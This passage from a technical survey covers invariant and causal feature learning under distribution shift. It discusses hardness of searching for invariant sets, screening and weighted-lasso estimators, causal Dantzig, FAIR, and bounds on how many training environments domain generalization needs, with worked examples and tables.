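Song and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about inferring that a problem is hard from the failure of particular algorithms. Earlier theorems had shown that gradient-based methods and a broad class of statistical methods cannot learn the cosine rule efficiently, even without noise. Yet when the noise is zero or exponentially small, an algorithm from number theory finds $v$ in polynomial time from only $d+1$ samples. Much of the evidence for the planted clique conjecture also consists of theorems that rule out particular classes of algorithms.

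### Experiments on computation and sample size

Zhou and colleagues also compared exhaustive search with faster methods on simulated data, using the same defaults as in their diversity tests (20 features, 4 of them invariant, and 4 environments). Some spurious features were also partly stable across environments. The best polynomial-time method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to select features with the same accuracy. On a fixed dataset, accuracy rose steadily from simple filtering, which checks features one at a time, to greedy selection, then to a broader partial search, and finally to exhaustive search.

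These simulations do not implement the construction in the theorem, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim they do. There are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features out of 20, so the exhaustive search is quick. If the number of invariant features stays at 4 as $d$ grows, the search takes on the order of $d^4$ steps, which is polynomial time. The faster methods also succeeded once they had enough data, whereas the hypothesis implies that no polynomial amount of data would be enough. The factor of 27 measures the advantage over the methods Zhou and colleagues tried, and a better efficient method might reduce it.

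A related comparison used the coloured digits, with the separation between environments set to 0.4. The table gives accuracy in the new environment for two total training set sizes. The greyscale "oracle" receives images without colour, while Adv-Color receives the coloured images but is trained explicitly to suppress colour information.

| Method | 500 samples | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale oracle | 0.820 | 0.930 |
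| Adv-Color | 0.745 | 0.915 |
| IRM | 0.720 | 0.910 |
| ERM | 0.690 | 0.900 |

IRM trails the oracle by ten points with 500 samples and by two with 2,000. Zhou and colleagues caution that the oracle receives a different input, and that the gap suggests how difficult it is to discover stable features from limited data but does not prove computational hardness for deep networks.

The Adv-Color results support this caution. Adv-Color is given colour as the feature to ignore, yet with 500 samples it is still 7.5 points behind the oracle. Only 2.5 points of IRM's 10-point gap could therefore come from having to find the unstable feature, and that is about the size of the variation between runs. ERM, which does not look for stable features, also closed most of its gap, from 13 points to 3. A shortage of data can explain these results without any computational barrier.

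## Assumptions that make the search efficient

An efficient search for an invariant set has to rely on a property of the data that the hard problems lack. For example, if the invariant variables are uncorrelated with one another, an algorithm can recognise each one individually, without testing larger sets.

### One variable at a time

Suppose the label is $Y=\sum_{i\in S^*}\beta_i^*X_i+\varepsilon$, where $S^*$ is the invariant set and the noise $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the variables in it. Gu and colleagues work out what follows if, in every environment, no two variables in $S^*$ are correlated. A regression on a single variable $j$ in $S^*$ then has the coefficient

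$$\frac{\mathbb E_e[X_jY]}{\mathbb E_e[X_j^2]}=\beta_j^*,$$

because the other invariant variables and the noise add nothing to the numerator. This coefficient is the same in every environment. For a variable that would bias a pooled regression, the identification condition of Fan and colleagues guarantees that the coefficient changes. Marginal screening therefore runs one small regression per variable in each environment and discards every variable whose coefficient changes. Some irrelevant variables may survive, but at the population level a pooled regression on the survivors still has the right coefficients.

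Gu and colleagues give an example with one cause and two effects:

$$X_1\leftarrow\varepsilon_1,\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\varepsilon_0,\qquad X_2\leftarrow a_2Y+\text{noise},\qquad X_3\leftarrow a_3Y+\text{noise}.$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ have variance 1, and the others are scaled so that $X_2$ and $X_3$ also have variance 1. The strengths $(a_2,a_3)$ are $(2/3,2/3)$ in the first environment and $(1/2,1/4)$ in the second. The single-variable coefficient falls from 1.33 to 1 for $X_2$ and from 1.33 to 0.5 for $X_3$, but it is 1 in both environments for $X_1$, so only $X_1$ remains.

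The assumption excludes many problems, since the causes of a label are often related. Take $Y=X_1+X_2+\text{noise}$, where both causes have variance 1 and their correlation is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in another. Their single-variable coefficients rise from 1 to 1.5, so screening discards both. Screening also fails on the NP-hard problems. In the one-clause example, every variable has a coefficient of 1 in the first environment and 1.0125 in the second, so screening discards them all, although seven invariant sets exist. This happens even though the variables are all uncorrelated in the first environment, so the assumption has to hold in every environment.

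Data can only partly test this assumption. One can check that the variables left after screening are uncorrelated and that their joint regression is stable, but neither check shows whether screening has removed a cause.

### A penalty instead of a yes-or-no test

Screening makes an all-or-nothing decision about each variable. Gu and colleagues turn it into a weighted $L_1$ estimator, a version of the lasso that penalises each variable according to how much its coefficient varies. It minimises

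$$\frac{1}{2|\mathcal E|}\sum_e\mathbb E_e\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big]+\gamma\sum_j w(j)\,|\beta_j|,$$

$$w(j)=\sqrt{\frac1{|\mathcal E|}\sum_e\mathbb E_e[X_j^2]\,\big(b_j^{(e)}-b_j\big)^2},$$

where $b_j^{(e)}$ is the single-variable coefficient in environment $e$ and $b_j$ is the pooled one. The objective is convex, so a standard lasso solver finds its global minimum. At $\gamma=0$ it is pooled least squares. A large $\gamma$ removes every variable with a positive weight, and under the assumption above this leaves the invariant solution.

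In the example, the weights are $0$, $1/6$ and $5/12$. (Gu and colleagues print $1/4$ for the last weight, but their equations give $5/12$.) The table compares the resulting rules by mean squared error in training and in two new environments. The effects weaken to $a_2=a_3=1/4$ in one new environment and reverse to $-1/2$ and $-1/4$ in the other.

| $\gamma$ | Weights on $X_1,X_2,X_3$ | Training | Effects weakened | Effects reversed |
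|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43, 0.75, 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.21 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.38, 0 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| 3.5 or more | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule at $\gamma=2$ is the best of the three when the effects have only weakened. It still uses $X_2$ to predict, but relies on it less than least squares does. Methods such as EILLS, which impose exact invariance, have to keep or drop $X_2$ entirely.

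The estimator also has a robustness interpretation that does not require an invariant set to exist. In this interpretation, the pooled covariances of the inputs stay fixed, but the covariance of the label with each input $j$ can shift by up to $\gamma w(j)$. The worst such shift adds $2\gamma\sum_jw(j)|\beta_j|$ to the mean squared error (apart from the variance of the label, which does not depend on $\beta$). Half of this is the penalty, so the estimator minimises the worst-case error over these shifts. The label's covariance with $X_1$ cannot shift, and its covariance with $X_3$ can shift more than its covariance with $X_2$.

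This guarantee does not cover the reversed environment in the table. When the effect $X_2$ changes sign, so does its covariance with $X_1$, which the adversary is not allowed to change. Removing $X_2$ altogether does protect against this environment, but that requires $\gamma\ge3.5$.

### Paying for larger sets

To handle correlated causes, Gu and colleagues add a computational budget $k$ to the weights. The weight $w_k(j)$ is the smallest variation of any regression that includes variable $j$ and at most $k-1$ others. This weight is zero if $j$ belongs to some invariant set of at most $k$ variables. In the example with two correlated causes, the pair $\{X_1,X_2\}$ is invariant, so a budget of 2 gives both causes a weight of zero.

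The assumption is now that every variable in $S^*$ belongs to an invariant set of at most $k$ variables. Together with the identification condition, this guarantees that a large enough $\gamma$ gives the invariant solution exactly at the population level. Gu and colleagues name two situations in which a small $k$ is enough. In the first, $S^*$ splits into blocks of at most $k$ variables, with no correlation between blocks in any environment. In the second, the environments leave the label's direct and indirect causes undisturbed, as might happen with two hospitals that have similar patients but different scanners. Even $k=1$ is then enough, however correlated the causes are, because their joint distribution with the label is the same in every environment.

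With 100 variables, the method examines 100 sets at $k=1$, 5,050 at $k=2$ and 166,750 at $k=3$, but more than $10^{13}$ at $k=10$. Once $k$ reaches the size of $S^*$, the assumption holds automatically and the method solves the same problems as EILLS, with a similar amount of computation. The NP-hard problems require $k$ to be this large because their large invariant sets have no smaller invariant subsets.

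One cannot confirm from the data that a given budget $k$ is large enough. If it is too small, some true cause has a positive weight, and a large $\gamma$ removes it. Raising $k$ can expose the problem if the answer changes, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that $k$ is large enough, because the smallest useful set might be larger than any $k$ tried. A larger $k$ can also lower the weights of the spurious variables, because it allows more regressions that include them, so removing them takes a larger $\gamma$.

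### Finite samples, stocks and climate

For data with light tails and well-conditioned covariances, Gu and colleagues bound the estimation error. If a moderate $\gamma$ is enough to reach the invariant solution, the coefficient error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,(\log n+k\log d)}{n}}$$

with $n$ samples per environment. With 100 variables, 10,000 samples from each of two environments and $k=2$, this is 0.43, ignoring constants, compared with 0.07 for the leading term of the EILLS bound. So the guarantee for the fast method is weaker, and it doesn't improve with the number of environments. It still goes to zero as the sample grows, which no polynomial-time method can guarantee without an extra assumption unless P = NP. If there are more variables than samples, a second, ordinary lasso penalty keeps the required sample roughly proportional to the number of selected variables times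 $\log d$.

In the first application, Gu and colleagues predict the daily returns of two property companies, American Tower and Simon Property Group, from the same day's returns of 99 other large US stocks and the previous day's returns of all 100. They use two 100-day periods as training environments, 200 later days to set the penalties, and four further 100-day periods for testing. They report the worst $R^2$ over the four test periods, where a negative value means that always predicting zero would have been better. With $k=2$, their method averaged 0.13 for American Tower and 0.05 for Simon Property Group, while the lasso averaged $-0.20$ and $-0.02$. Since the lasso is the same estimator with $\gamma=0$, the comparison suggests that the weights helped. The only other positive result was 0.05 for American Tower, from PCMCI+, a method that infers causal graphs from time series.

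The second application is less decisive. The method predicted four climate measurements for 2020 from the preceding seven days of data, after training on data from 1950 and 2000. Its errors were 2.5% to 3.4% lower than the best competitor's, but all four differences were smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Neither application can show that the method found an invariant set, because the correct set is unknown and $\gamma$ was chosen for predictive accuracy on the validation data.

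### Environments that only add shifts

Causal Dantzig (2019) and anchor regression (2021), two methods from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, avoid the search entirely by assuming that all the variables follow linear equations with the same coefficients in every environment. An environment may only add a random shift to the inputs, independent of the existing noise.

Under this assumption, the covariance between each input and the label's noise is the same in every environment, even for inputs that are effects of the label. Write $\Sigma^{(e)}$ for the inputs' covariances and $u^{(e)}$ for their covariances with the label. Subtracting one environment from another cancels the noise term:

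$$\big(\Sigma^{(1)}-\Sigma^{(2)}\big)\beta^*=u^{(1)}-u^{(2)}.$$

Causal Dantzig is based on this equation, which is a linear system with as many equations as unknowns. The system has a unique solution if the shifts disturb the inputs in every direction.

In the earlier model, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with label noise of variance 0.5 and strength $s=1$. If the second environment adds independent shifts of variance 1 to both inputs, the equations are $\beta_1+\beta_2=1$ and $\beta_1+2\beta_2=1$, and their solution, $\beta=(1,0)$, is correct. If the second environment instead changes the strength to $s=2$, with no shifts, the equations become $0.5\beta_2=0$ and $0.5\beta_1+3\beta_2=1$, and the solution is $\beta=(2,0)$. The method picks the right variable but doubles its coefficient, and the resulting rule has the same error as always predicting zero.

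With two environments there are no spare equations, so the calculation can't reveal the mistake. A third environment adds equations, which may conflict. But in this example a third environment with $s=3$ gives $(2,0)$ again, so agreement between environments is only weak evidence for the assumption.

The approach resembles instrumental-variable regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects. An instrument is something that shifts the inputs and affects the label only through them, such as a lottery that decides who may join a training programme. Here the environment is the instrument. As in instrumental-variable regression, a hidden common cause of an input and the label does no harm if it acts in the same way in every environment. Anchor regression uses differences in means between environments. It penalises the part of the prediction error that environment membership can explain,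 and a larger penalty moves the answer from ordinary regression towards the instrumental-variable estimate. In the stock application, Gu and colleagues set the means to zero in each environment, which removes those differences. This would explain why they report a single result for anchor regression and the lasso.

Gu and colleagues object that such methods rely on an untestable assumption to select a solution. The NP-hard problems violate this assumption. On the one-clause problem, the linear system gives weights of 0.87 on each of the seven choices and 0.93 on the extra variable, and these weights do not form an invariant rule. But where the assumption is credible, such as when environments differ only through outside disturbances to the inputs, it makes a very fast calculation valid.

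### Requiring the covariances to stay the same

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, also claim efficient algorithms for linear models, with errors that shrink at the best possible rate. According to Gu and colleagues, FAIRM's model also requires the covariances among the invariant variables to be the same in every environment. This excludes any environment that makes a cause more variable. In Arjovsky and colleagues' first example, the variance of $X_1$ rises from 10 to 20, so even the correct set of variables would fail this requirement.

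Gu and colleagues respond that the extra requirement does not remove NP-hardness, based on their theorem about large sets of variables with unchanged covariances. In the hard cases, every variable passes when taken alone because its variance and its covariance with the label never change. Only the covariances between some pairs of variables change. Linking each such pair turns the task into finding a large group of variables with no links between them, a standard NP-hard problem.

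Both claims can be true because Li and Zhang also require the training environments to be diverse, and a strong enough diversity condition excludes the hard cases. For instance, if every unstable variable's variance or covariance with the label changed across environments, one could remove the unstable variables one at a time. The objection therefore shows that constant covariances alone don't make the search efficient, and that efficiency must depend on the diversity condition. One can test directly whether a proposed set has constant covariances, but not whether the true set does.

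### Four cases from Zhou and colleagues

Zhou and colleagues list four structures that allow estimation in polynomial time, or slightly more, with a squared error of order $k(d-k)/(n|\mathcal E|)$ up to logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the dimension of the invariant subspace. They state this theorem only informally. Their appendix gives precise versions for three of the structures, each with its own conditions and error bound, but doesn't give one for the fourth.

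If the invariant subspace has a sparse basis, a search only has to consider a few features at a time. Formally, the assumption is that the subspace consists of $k$ of the $d$ original features and that the correct set scores better than any other by a margin $\Delta$. The total sample size must then be of order $(k\log d)/\Delta^2$. But the algorithm searches exhaustively over sets of size $k$, so it is efficient only if $k$ stays small as the problem grows. Sparsity alone is not enough, because the hidden direction in the hardness theorem of Zhou and colleagues is also sparse.

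Spectral separation means that the differences between environments can be used to compute a matrix whose eigenvalues separate the invariant directions from the spurious ones. If the gap between the two groups of eigenvalues is $\Delta$, the squared error of the estimated subspace is of order $\|\hat M-M\|^2/\Delta^2$, where $M$ is the true matrix and $\hat M$ its estimate. Wang and colleagues use a difference of covariances in ISR-Cov, which is such a matrix under their assumptions. One can look for a gap in the estimated eigenvalues, but a spurious direction that happened not to change across environments would still look invariant, as it would in ISR-Cov.

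The third case relies on low-order moments, such as correlations. Screening computes each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and takes the difference between the largest and smallest values. If these ranges differ by at least $\Delta$ between invariant and spurious features, screening works with on the order of $\log(d|\mathcal E|)/\Delta^2$ samples per environment. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of features, so screening needs very little data.

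A correlation can change even when the regression coefficient does not. In the additive-shift example, the correlation of the true cause $X_1$ with the label rises from 0.71 to 0.87 because $X_1$ becomes more variable, while its coefficient stays at 1. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. They still require every spurious feature to change visibly. Their own hard construction violates this requirement because only the added feature $W$ changes.

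In the last case, the invariant features are uncorrelated with the spurious ones within each environment, so testing features one at a time suffices. The assumption of Gu and colleagues instead concerns correlations among the invariant variables. The condition here is hard to reconcile with the usual account of spurious features. In the main example of Zhou and colleagues, the spurious features are effects of the label, and the label depends on the invariant features, so the two groups are correlated whenever those effects are non-zero. The condition better suits other situations, such as a spurious feature that shares a hidden cause with the label but has no connection to the invariant features. Given a proposed division of the features into two groups, one could test the condition on data.

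### Gradient descent without a guarantee

Some methods make no further assumption about the data, but they are not guaranteed to find the invariant rule. Yin and colleagues proposed one such method, CoCo, for linear models in 2021. It multiplies each coefficient by the derivative of the loss with respect to that coefficient, and uses gradient descent to push these products towards zero in every environment. If all the products are zero, each variable either has zero weight or has a weight at which the derivative is zero in every environment. The invariant rule satisfies this condition, but so does the rule that always predicts zero. Gradient descent on the products alone will therefore end at zero if it starts close to zero.

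Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, describe CoCo as heuristic and note that it has no finite-sample guarantee. Their own method, FAIR, extends the idea behind EILLS to non-linear relations. It trains a predictor $g$ against one opponent $f^{(e)}$ per environment, with the objective

$$\min_g\max_{f^{(e)}}\ \sum_e\mathbb E_e[\ell(Y,g)]+\gamma\sum_e\mathbb E_e\Big[(Y-g)f^{(e)}-\tfrac12\big(f^{(e)}\big)^2\Big].$$

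Each opponent looks for a pattern in the predictor's errors, using only the variables that the predictor uses. If the opponents are flexible enough, the inner maximum is

$$\frac12\,\mathbb E_e\Big[\big(\mathbb E_e[Y\mid X_S]-g\big)^2\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of variables in use. The penalty is therefore zero only if $g$ is the best prediction from $S$ in every environment. Without the restriction on the opponents' variables, the method would reduce to ordinary regression.

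That restriction makes the problem combinatorial, because including or dropping a variable changes what the opponents may use. FAIR softens the choice with a Gumbel relaxation. In the usual form of this technique, each variable passes through a gate

$$a_j=\frac{1}{1+\exp\{-(\theta_j+\xi_j)/\tau\}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is a trainable number, $\xi_j$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. With $\theta_j+\xi_j=1$, the gate is 0.73 at $\tau=1$ and 0.99995 at $\tau=0.1$. Training lowers the temperature gradually, so the gates start out partly open and end up close to 0 or 1. Because the gates vary smoothly, gradient steps can adjust the predictor and the gates, alternating with steps that improve the opponents.

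FAIR's statistical theorem shows that, under the identification condition, two environments can be enough, and the error shrinks as fast as if the invariant variables had been known from the start. But the theorem applies to the global optimum, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach. One can check the invariance of any set of variables it returns by fitting a separate regression in each environment, but this does not rule out a larger or more predictive invariant set that gradient descent missed.

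In a 2024 test on a physical apparatus, the label was the light intensity behind two polarising filters. Its direct causes were three colour settings and the angles of the two filters. The other inputs were one effect of the label and four variables that were neither causes nor effects. With 1,000 samples from each of two environments, FAIR with neural networks recovered the five causes. A linear version missed the angles, and a non-linear version of invariant causal prediction selected no variables. When the experimenters strongly disturbed the effect, the $R^2$ of a pooled neural network fell by 0.2, while FAIR, refitted on its selected variables, stayed close to the 0.91 of a network given the true causes. With 200 samples, FAIR sometimes chose the wrong variables but still predicted better than the pooled regression. Ten inputs have only 1,024 subsets, so the test is stronger evidence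 about the objective than about the ability of gradient descent to search a large space.

An image experiment involved a larger search, over 500 features that a pretrained network had extracted from bird photographs. The background matched the bird in 90–95% of the photographs in one training environment and 70–75% in the other, but in only 2% in the test. A linear version of FAIR performed almost as well as a classifier trained on data with no link between bird and background. IRM did worse than a lasso fitted to the second training environment alone. Gradient descent can evidently give useful predictions even when there are too many subsets to enumerate, in this case about $10^{150}$. Whether it found the best invariant set is unknown, because no one can compute that set for comparison.

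## How guarantees depend on where new environments come from

The case for an invariant predictor is strongest when the unstable relations can change without limit, as in the worst-case theorem of Fan and colleagues. Many users face a milder situation, in which nobody has chosen the new environment to make the model fail. An example is a company that trains a diagnostic model on data from 50 hospitals and sells it to a 51st.

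The new environment may be a random draw from the same source as the training environments, or an adversary may choose it from some permitted set. Either assumption links new environments to the training environments. Without such a link, the earlier impossibility results apply.

In the cows and camels example, suppose that at 99% of farms at least 70% of the animals stand on their usual ground, and at the other 1% none do. If farms are drawn at random, a classifier that uses only the background has an error of at most 0.3 at 99% of them. But an adversary who may pick any farm will pick one where the classifier is always wrong.

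### PAC learning and the VC dimension

The theory of random environments builds on the theory of random examples. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner receives independent examples from one unknown distribution and picks a classifier $\hat h$ from a class $\mathcal H$. The class is learnable if, for every accuracy $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, some finite number of examples guarantees

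$$\Pr\Big[\mathrm{err}(\hat h)\le\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{err}(h)+\epsilon\Big]\ge1-\delta$$

whatever the distribution. (This version allows for noisy labels.)

How many examples this takes depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that assign 1 to numbers at or above some threshold and 0 to the rest have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but cannot assign 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. With VC dimension $d$, on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough. A class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable.

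Similar reasoning works with whole environments in place of examples. If a classifier fails in more than a tenth of all environments, it passes in all $E$ randomly drawn ones with probability below $0.9^E$. When a learner chooses among a million classifiers, the probability that any of the bad ones passes in all $E$ is at most $10^6\times0.9^E$, which is below 5% with 160 environments. Most useful classes are infinite, so the bound needs a different measure of class size than the number of classifiers.

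### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, supply one. In their model, nature draws $E$ training environments independently from a distribution $\mathcal P$ over environments, and later draws the new environment from $\mathcal P$ too. Write $\mathrm{err}_e(h)$ for the fraction of examples that $h$ misclassifies in environment $e$. The learner should find a classifier with

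$$\Pr_{e\sim\mathcal P}\big[\mathrm{err}_e(\hat h)\le\tau\big]\ge1-\gamma,$$

that is, with error at most $\tau$ in all but a fraction $\gamma$ of new environments.

A set $S$ of environments is $\alpha$-shattered at $\tau$ if for every subset $T$ of $S$ some classifier $h_T$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_e(h_T)<\tau-\alpha\ \text{ for } e\in T,\qquad \mathrm{err}_e(h_T)>\tau\ \text{ for } e\in S\setminus T.$$

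The domain shattering dimension, $d_{\text{dom}}$, is the size of the largest shattered set of environments. Low error in some environments of a shattered set is not evidence of low error in the others.

We can see this with the threshold classifiers and only two environments. In environment A, 60% of the examples have input 0 and label 0, 20% have input 0 and label 1, and 20% have input 2 and label 1. In environment B, 60% have input 0 and label 0, 20% have input 1 and label 1, and 20% have input 3 and label 0.

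| Threshold | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

All four patterns of low and high error occur, so the pair is shattered at $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.05$. The domain shattering dimension of this family is 2, although the VC dimension of the class is 1. Thresholds 1 and 2 both work in A, but only threshold 1 also works in B, so a learner that has seen only A cannot tell which to choose.

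The dimension depends on both the environments and the classifiers. If all the environments are nearly alike, the dimension is at most 1, however rich the class of classifiers is.

### The min-max algorithm

Dwork and colleagues analyse a simple algorithm. It estimates every classifier's error in every training environment and returns the classifier whose worst estimate is lowest:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \max_{e\in\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}}\ \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_e(h).$$

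Suppose that the estimates are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, which takes on the order of $(d+\log(E/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples from each environment. Suppose also that some classifier in $\mathcal H$ has error at most $\tau-\alpha-2\varepsilon$ in every environment that $\mathcal P$ can produce. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fraction of new environments in which $\hat h$ has error above $\tau$ is at most of order

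$$\frac{d_{\text{dom}}\log^2E+\log(1/\delta)}{E}.$$

The proof first shows that $\hat h$ does well in training. The good classifier's estimated error is below $\tau-\alpha-\varepsilon$ everywhere, so the worst estimate for $\hat h$ is too, and its true error is below $\tau-\alpha$ in every training environment. The proof then shows that a classifier is unlikely to have low error in all these environments but high error in many others. Dwork and colleagues mark each classifier in each environment as good (error below $\tau-\alpha$), bad (above $\tau$) or undecided. By a combinatorial lemma, $E^{O(d_{\text{dom}}\log E)}$ patterns of good and bad are enough to represent all the classifiers on $E$ environments. This number replaces the million in the earlier calculation, and its logarithm produces the factor $\log^2E$.

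Ordinary training on pooled data (ERM) has no such guarantee. Dwork and colleagues compare one classifier that has error 0.3 in every environment with another that has error 0 in half the environments and 0.5 in the other half. ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, but that classifier misses a target error of 0.3 in half the environments.

This guarantee does not require an invariant predictor. The background classifier from the farm example meets the target with $\tau=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.01$, and the min-max algorithm may well return a similar classifier. This weakens the goal, because the guarantee does not limit the error at the remaining 1% of farms. But the learner no longer has to find an invariant set, so the NP-hardness theorem of Gu and colleagues does not directly apply. The min-max search may be slow for other reasons, since the theorem behind this guarantee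 covers only the number of environments and samples and assumes the minimiser has already been found.

### How many environments this takes

The VC dimension $d$ limits the domain shattering dimension. Dwork and colleagues prove that for every family of environments and every $\alpha$ below 1/2,

$$d_{\text{dom}}=O\big(d\log(1/\alpha)\big).$$

To see why, suppose $k$ environments are shattered. Then there are $2^k$ classifiers, any two of which differ in error by more than $\alpha$ in at least one environment. About $k/\alpha^2$ examples from each environment are enough to preserve these differences, so the $2^k$ classifiers all label the combined sample differently. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $N$ points in at most $(eN/d)^d$ ways. Here $N$ is of order $k^2/\alpha^2$, so $k$ is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$. Any PAC learnable class is therefore also learnable in this model,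 provided that some classifier works across the environments.

Some families attain the bound. For threshold classifiers, shattering $k$ environments requires $2^k$ thresholds. As the threshold moves along the line, the error in some environments must switch between low and high many times. Each switch uses up some of the environment's probability, so the gap between low and high error shrinks roughly like $2^{-k}$. The construction of Dwork and colleagues shatters four environments at a margin of 0.01 and seven at 0.001. Using $d$ separate copies of the line multiplies both the VC dimension and the number of shattered environments by $d$.

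A lower bound on the number of environments cannot hold for every family. If the environments have no inputs in common, a learner who knows the family can use the best classifier for all of them without seeing any data, even if $d_{\text{dom}}$ is large. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a few environments to the family. One is an easy environment $e_0$ in which every classifier in $\mathcal H$ is always right. (It exists if, for example, all the classifiers agree on some input.) For each shattered environment $e_i$ they also add a counterpart, which mixes $e_0$ with a copy of $e_i$ whose labels are flipped:

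$$e_i'=(1-\lambda)\,e_0+\lambda\,(\text{flipped } e_i),\qquad\lambda=\frac{\tau-\alpha}{1-\tau}.$$

Any classifier that does well in $e_i$ does badly in $e_i'$. Nature includes one of the two in its distribution, chosen by a coin flip, and a learner who has not seen which can only guess. This is the argument from two indistinguishable worlds again, with a separate pair for each shattered environment. If most draws come from $e_0$, the learner sees few of the others, and the fraction of failures is at least of order

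$$\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{d_{\text{dom}}+\log(1/\delta)}{E}\Big\}.$$

The proof shows that the failure rate is at least $d_{\text{dom}}/(16E)$ when this fraction is below 1/8, where $d_{\text{dom}}$ is the dimension and $E$ is the number of environments. With a dimension of 16, reducing the failure rate to 1% takes at least 100 environments.

The two bounds match up to a factor of $\log^2E$, but at slightly different error thresholds. At $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the upper bound applies to errors above 0.3, and the lower bound to learners with a target error below about 0.263. Both assume that a classifier with error below 0.25 exists. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the bounds and that the dimension is generally difficult to compute.

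### Similar environments

The dimension may be much smaller than the VC bound suggests if one can describe how the environments resemble each other. Call two environments close if every classifier with error at most $\tau$ in at least one of them has errors in the two that differ by at most $\alpha/2$. Suppose every environment in the family is close to one of $N$ representative environments. Two environments close to the same representative cannot both belong to a shattered set, because no classifier has error below $\tau-\alpha$ in one and above $\tau$ in the other. The dimension is therefore at most $N$.

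*Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper that assumes the same random draws of environments, does look for invariance. Its method trains an encoder together with a predictor and an opponent, which is trained to identify the environment each encoded input came from. The encoder is trained to make the opponent fail while keeping the predictor accurate. The paper's guarantee covers only unseen environments within a bounded distance of the training environments. The later theorem of Dwork and colleagues replaces this requirement with the assumption that a single classifier works in almost every environment.

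### Predicting a set of labels

When no single classifier is good enough in every environment, a predictor can return several labels instead of one, such as two possible diseases for a patient. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, count such a predictor as successful in an environment if, for each label, the set includes that label in more than, say, 90% of the cases where it is correct. A predictor that always listed every label would meet this criterion, so the sets should also be small.

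Uniform convergence means that, with enough randomly drawn environments, the failure rate in training is close to the failure rate over all environments for every predictor in the class at once. It holds exactly when a version of the VC dimension for environments is finite. The number of environments needed is then of order (dimension + $\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$. For predictors that use one linear classifier per label, the dimension is at most twice the number of labels if there is a single input variable, but it is infinite if there are two or more inputs and the environments are unrestricted.

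The proof puts all the inputs on a circle, where a linear classifier through the centre accepts one half. Rotating the classifier slightly drops a short arc from one end of that half and adds one at the other. Tsibulsky and colleagues spread each environment's probability over these arcs so that, as the classifier rotates, the set of environments where it succeeds runs through every possible subset.

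The failures in this construction are very small. With ten environments and a target of 90%, the classifier includes the correct label 90% of the time in environments where it succeeds and 89.998% of the time in those where it fails. Dwork and colleagues' definition has a margin $\alpha$ that ignores such differences, and their bound $d\log(1/\alpha)$ becomes infinite as $\alpha$ goes to zero. The negative result therefore shows that the exact pass rate may not carry over to new environments, but it does not rule out a guarantee with some tolerance.

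Restricting the environments also restores convergence. Suppose that the inputs with a given label are Gaussian in every environment, with any mean and with covariances that differ only by a scale factor. A linear classifier then meets the target for that label exactly when

$$w\cdot\mu_e+b\ \ge\ z\,\sigma_e\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w},$$

where $\mu_e$ is the mean, $\sigma_e^2$ the scale factor, $\Sigma$ the common covariance and $z$ a constant set by the target. This condition is linear in $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$. With $p$ inputs, each environment is therefore a point with $p+1$ coordinates for each label, and ordinary VC theory applies. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that on the order of

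$$\frac{L^2\,(p+\log(L/\delta))}{\epsilon^2}$$

environments are enough with $L$ labels. Any linear predictor that meets the target in all of them then fails in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new ones.

Another experiment used a neural-network method that aims for 90% coverage of every label while keeping the prediction sets small. On satellite images with three classes, where each combination of region and year was an environment, it reached the target in 72% of new environments, compared with 8% for ordinary training. Its typical set contained 1.10 labels. On tumour scans, with patients as environments, it reached the target for 71% of new patients, compared with 63% for ordinary training. A more cautious method reached the target for 93% of patients, but its typical set contained 1.79 of the two possible labels, which makes it of little use for diagnosis. These data do not satisfy the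 Gaussian assumption, and the first method missed its target in more than a quarter of new environments in both tests.

### When grouped data make learning easier

Environments can also help with computation. In *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020) also draw environments at random but aim only for low average error over them. This target is easy in one sense, because a learner can keep one example from each environment and discard the rest, which leaves independent examples from the overall mixture, so ordinary PAC theory applies. Garg and colleagues give three cases in which the examples this would discard make an efficient algorithm possible.

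In the first setting, the same rule determines the correct label everywhere, but each environment flips labels at its own constant rate, below some known limit under one half. In 2020, Garg and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for the problem where each example can have its own rate, even for simple classes. When the rate is constant within each environment, the learner can train a separate classifier in each one and use it to correct the label of one held-out example. This produces one clean example per environment, and an ordinary learner can train on those. The method works for any class that is efficiently learnable under constant noise, but it needs many examples from each environment. Whether a constant number would be enough is an open problem.

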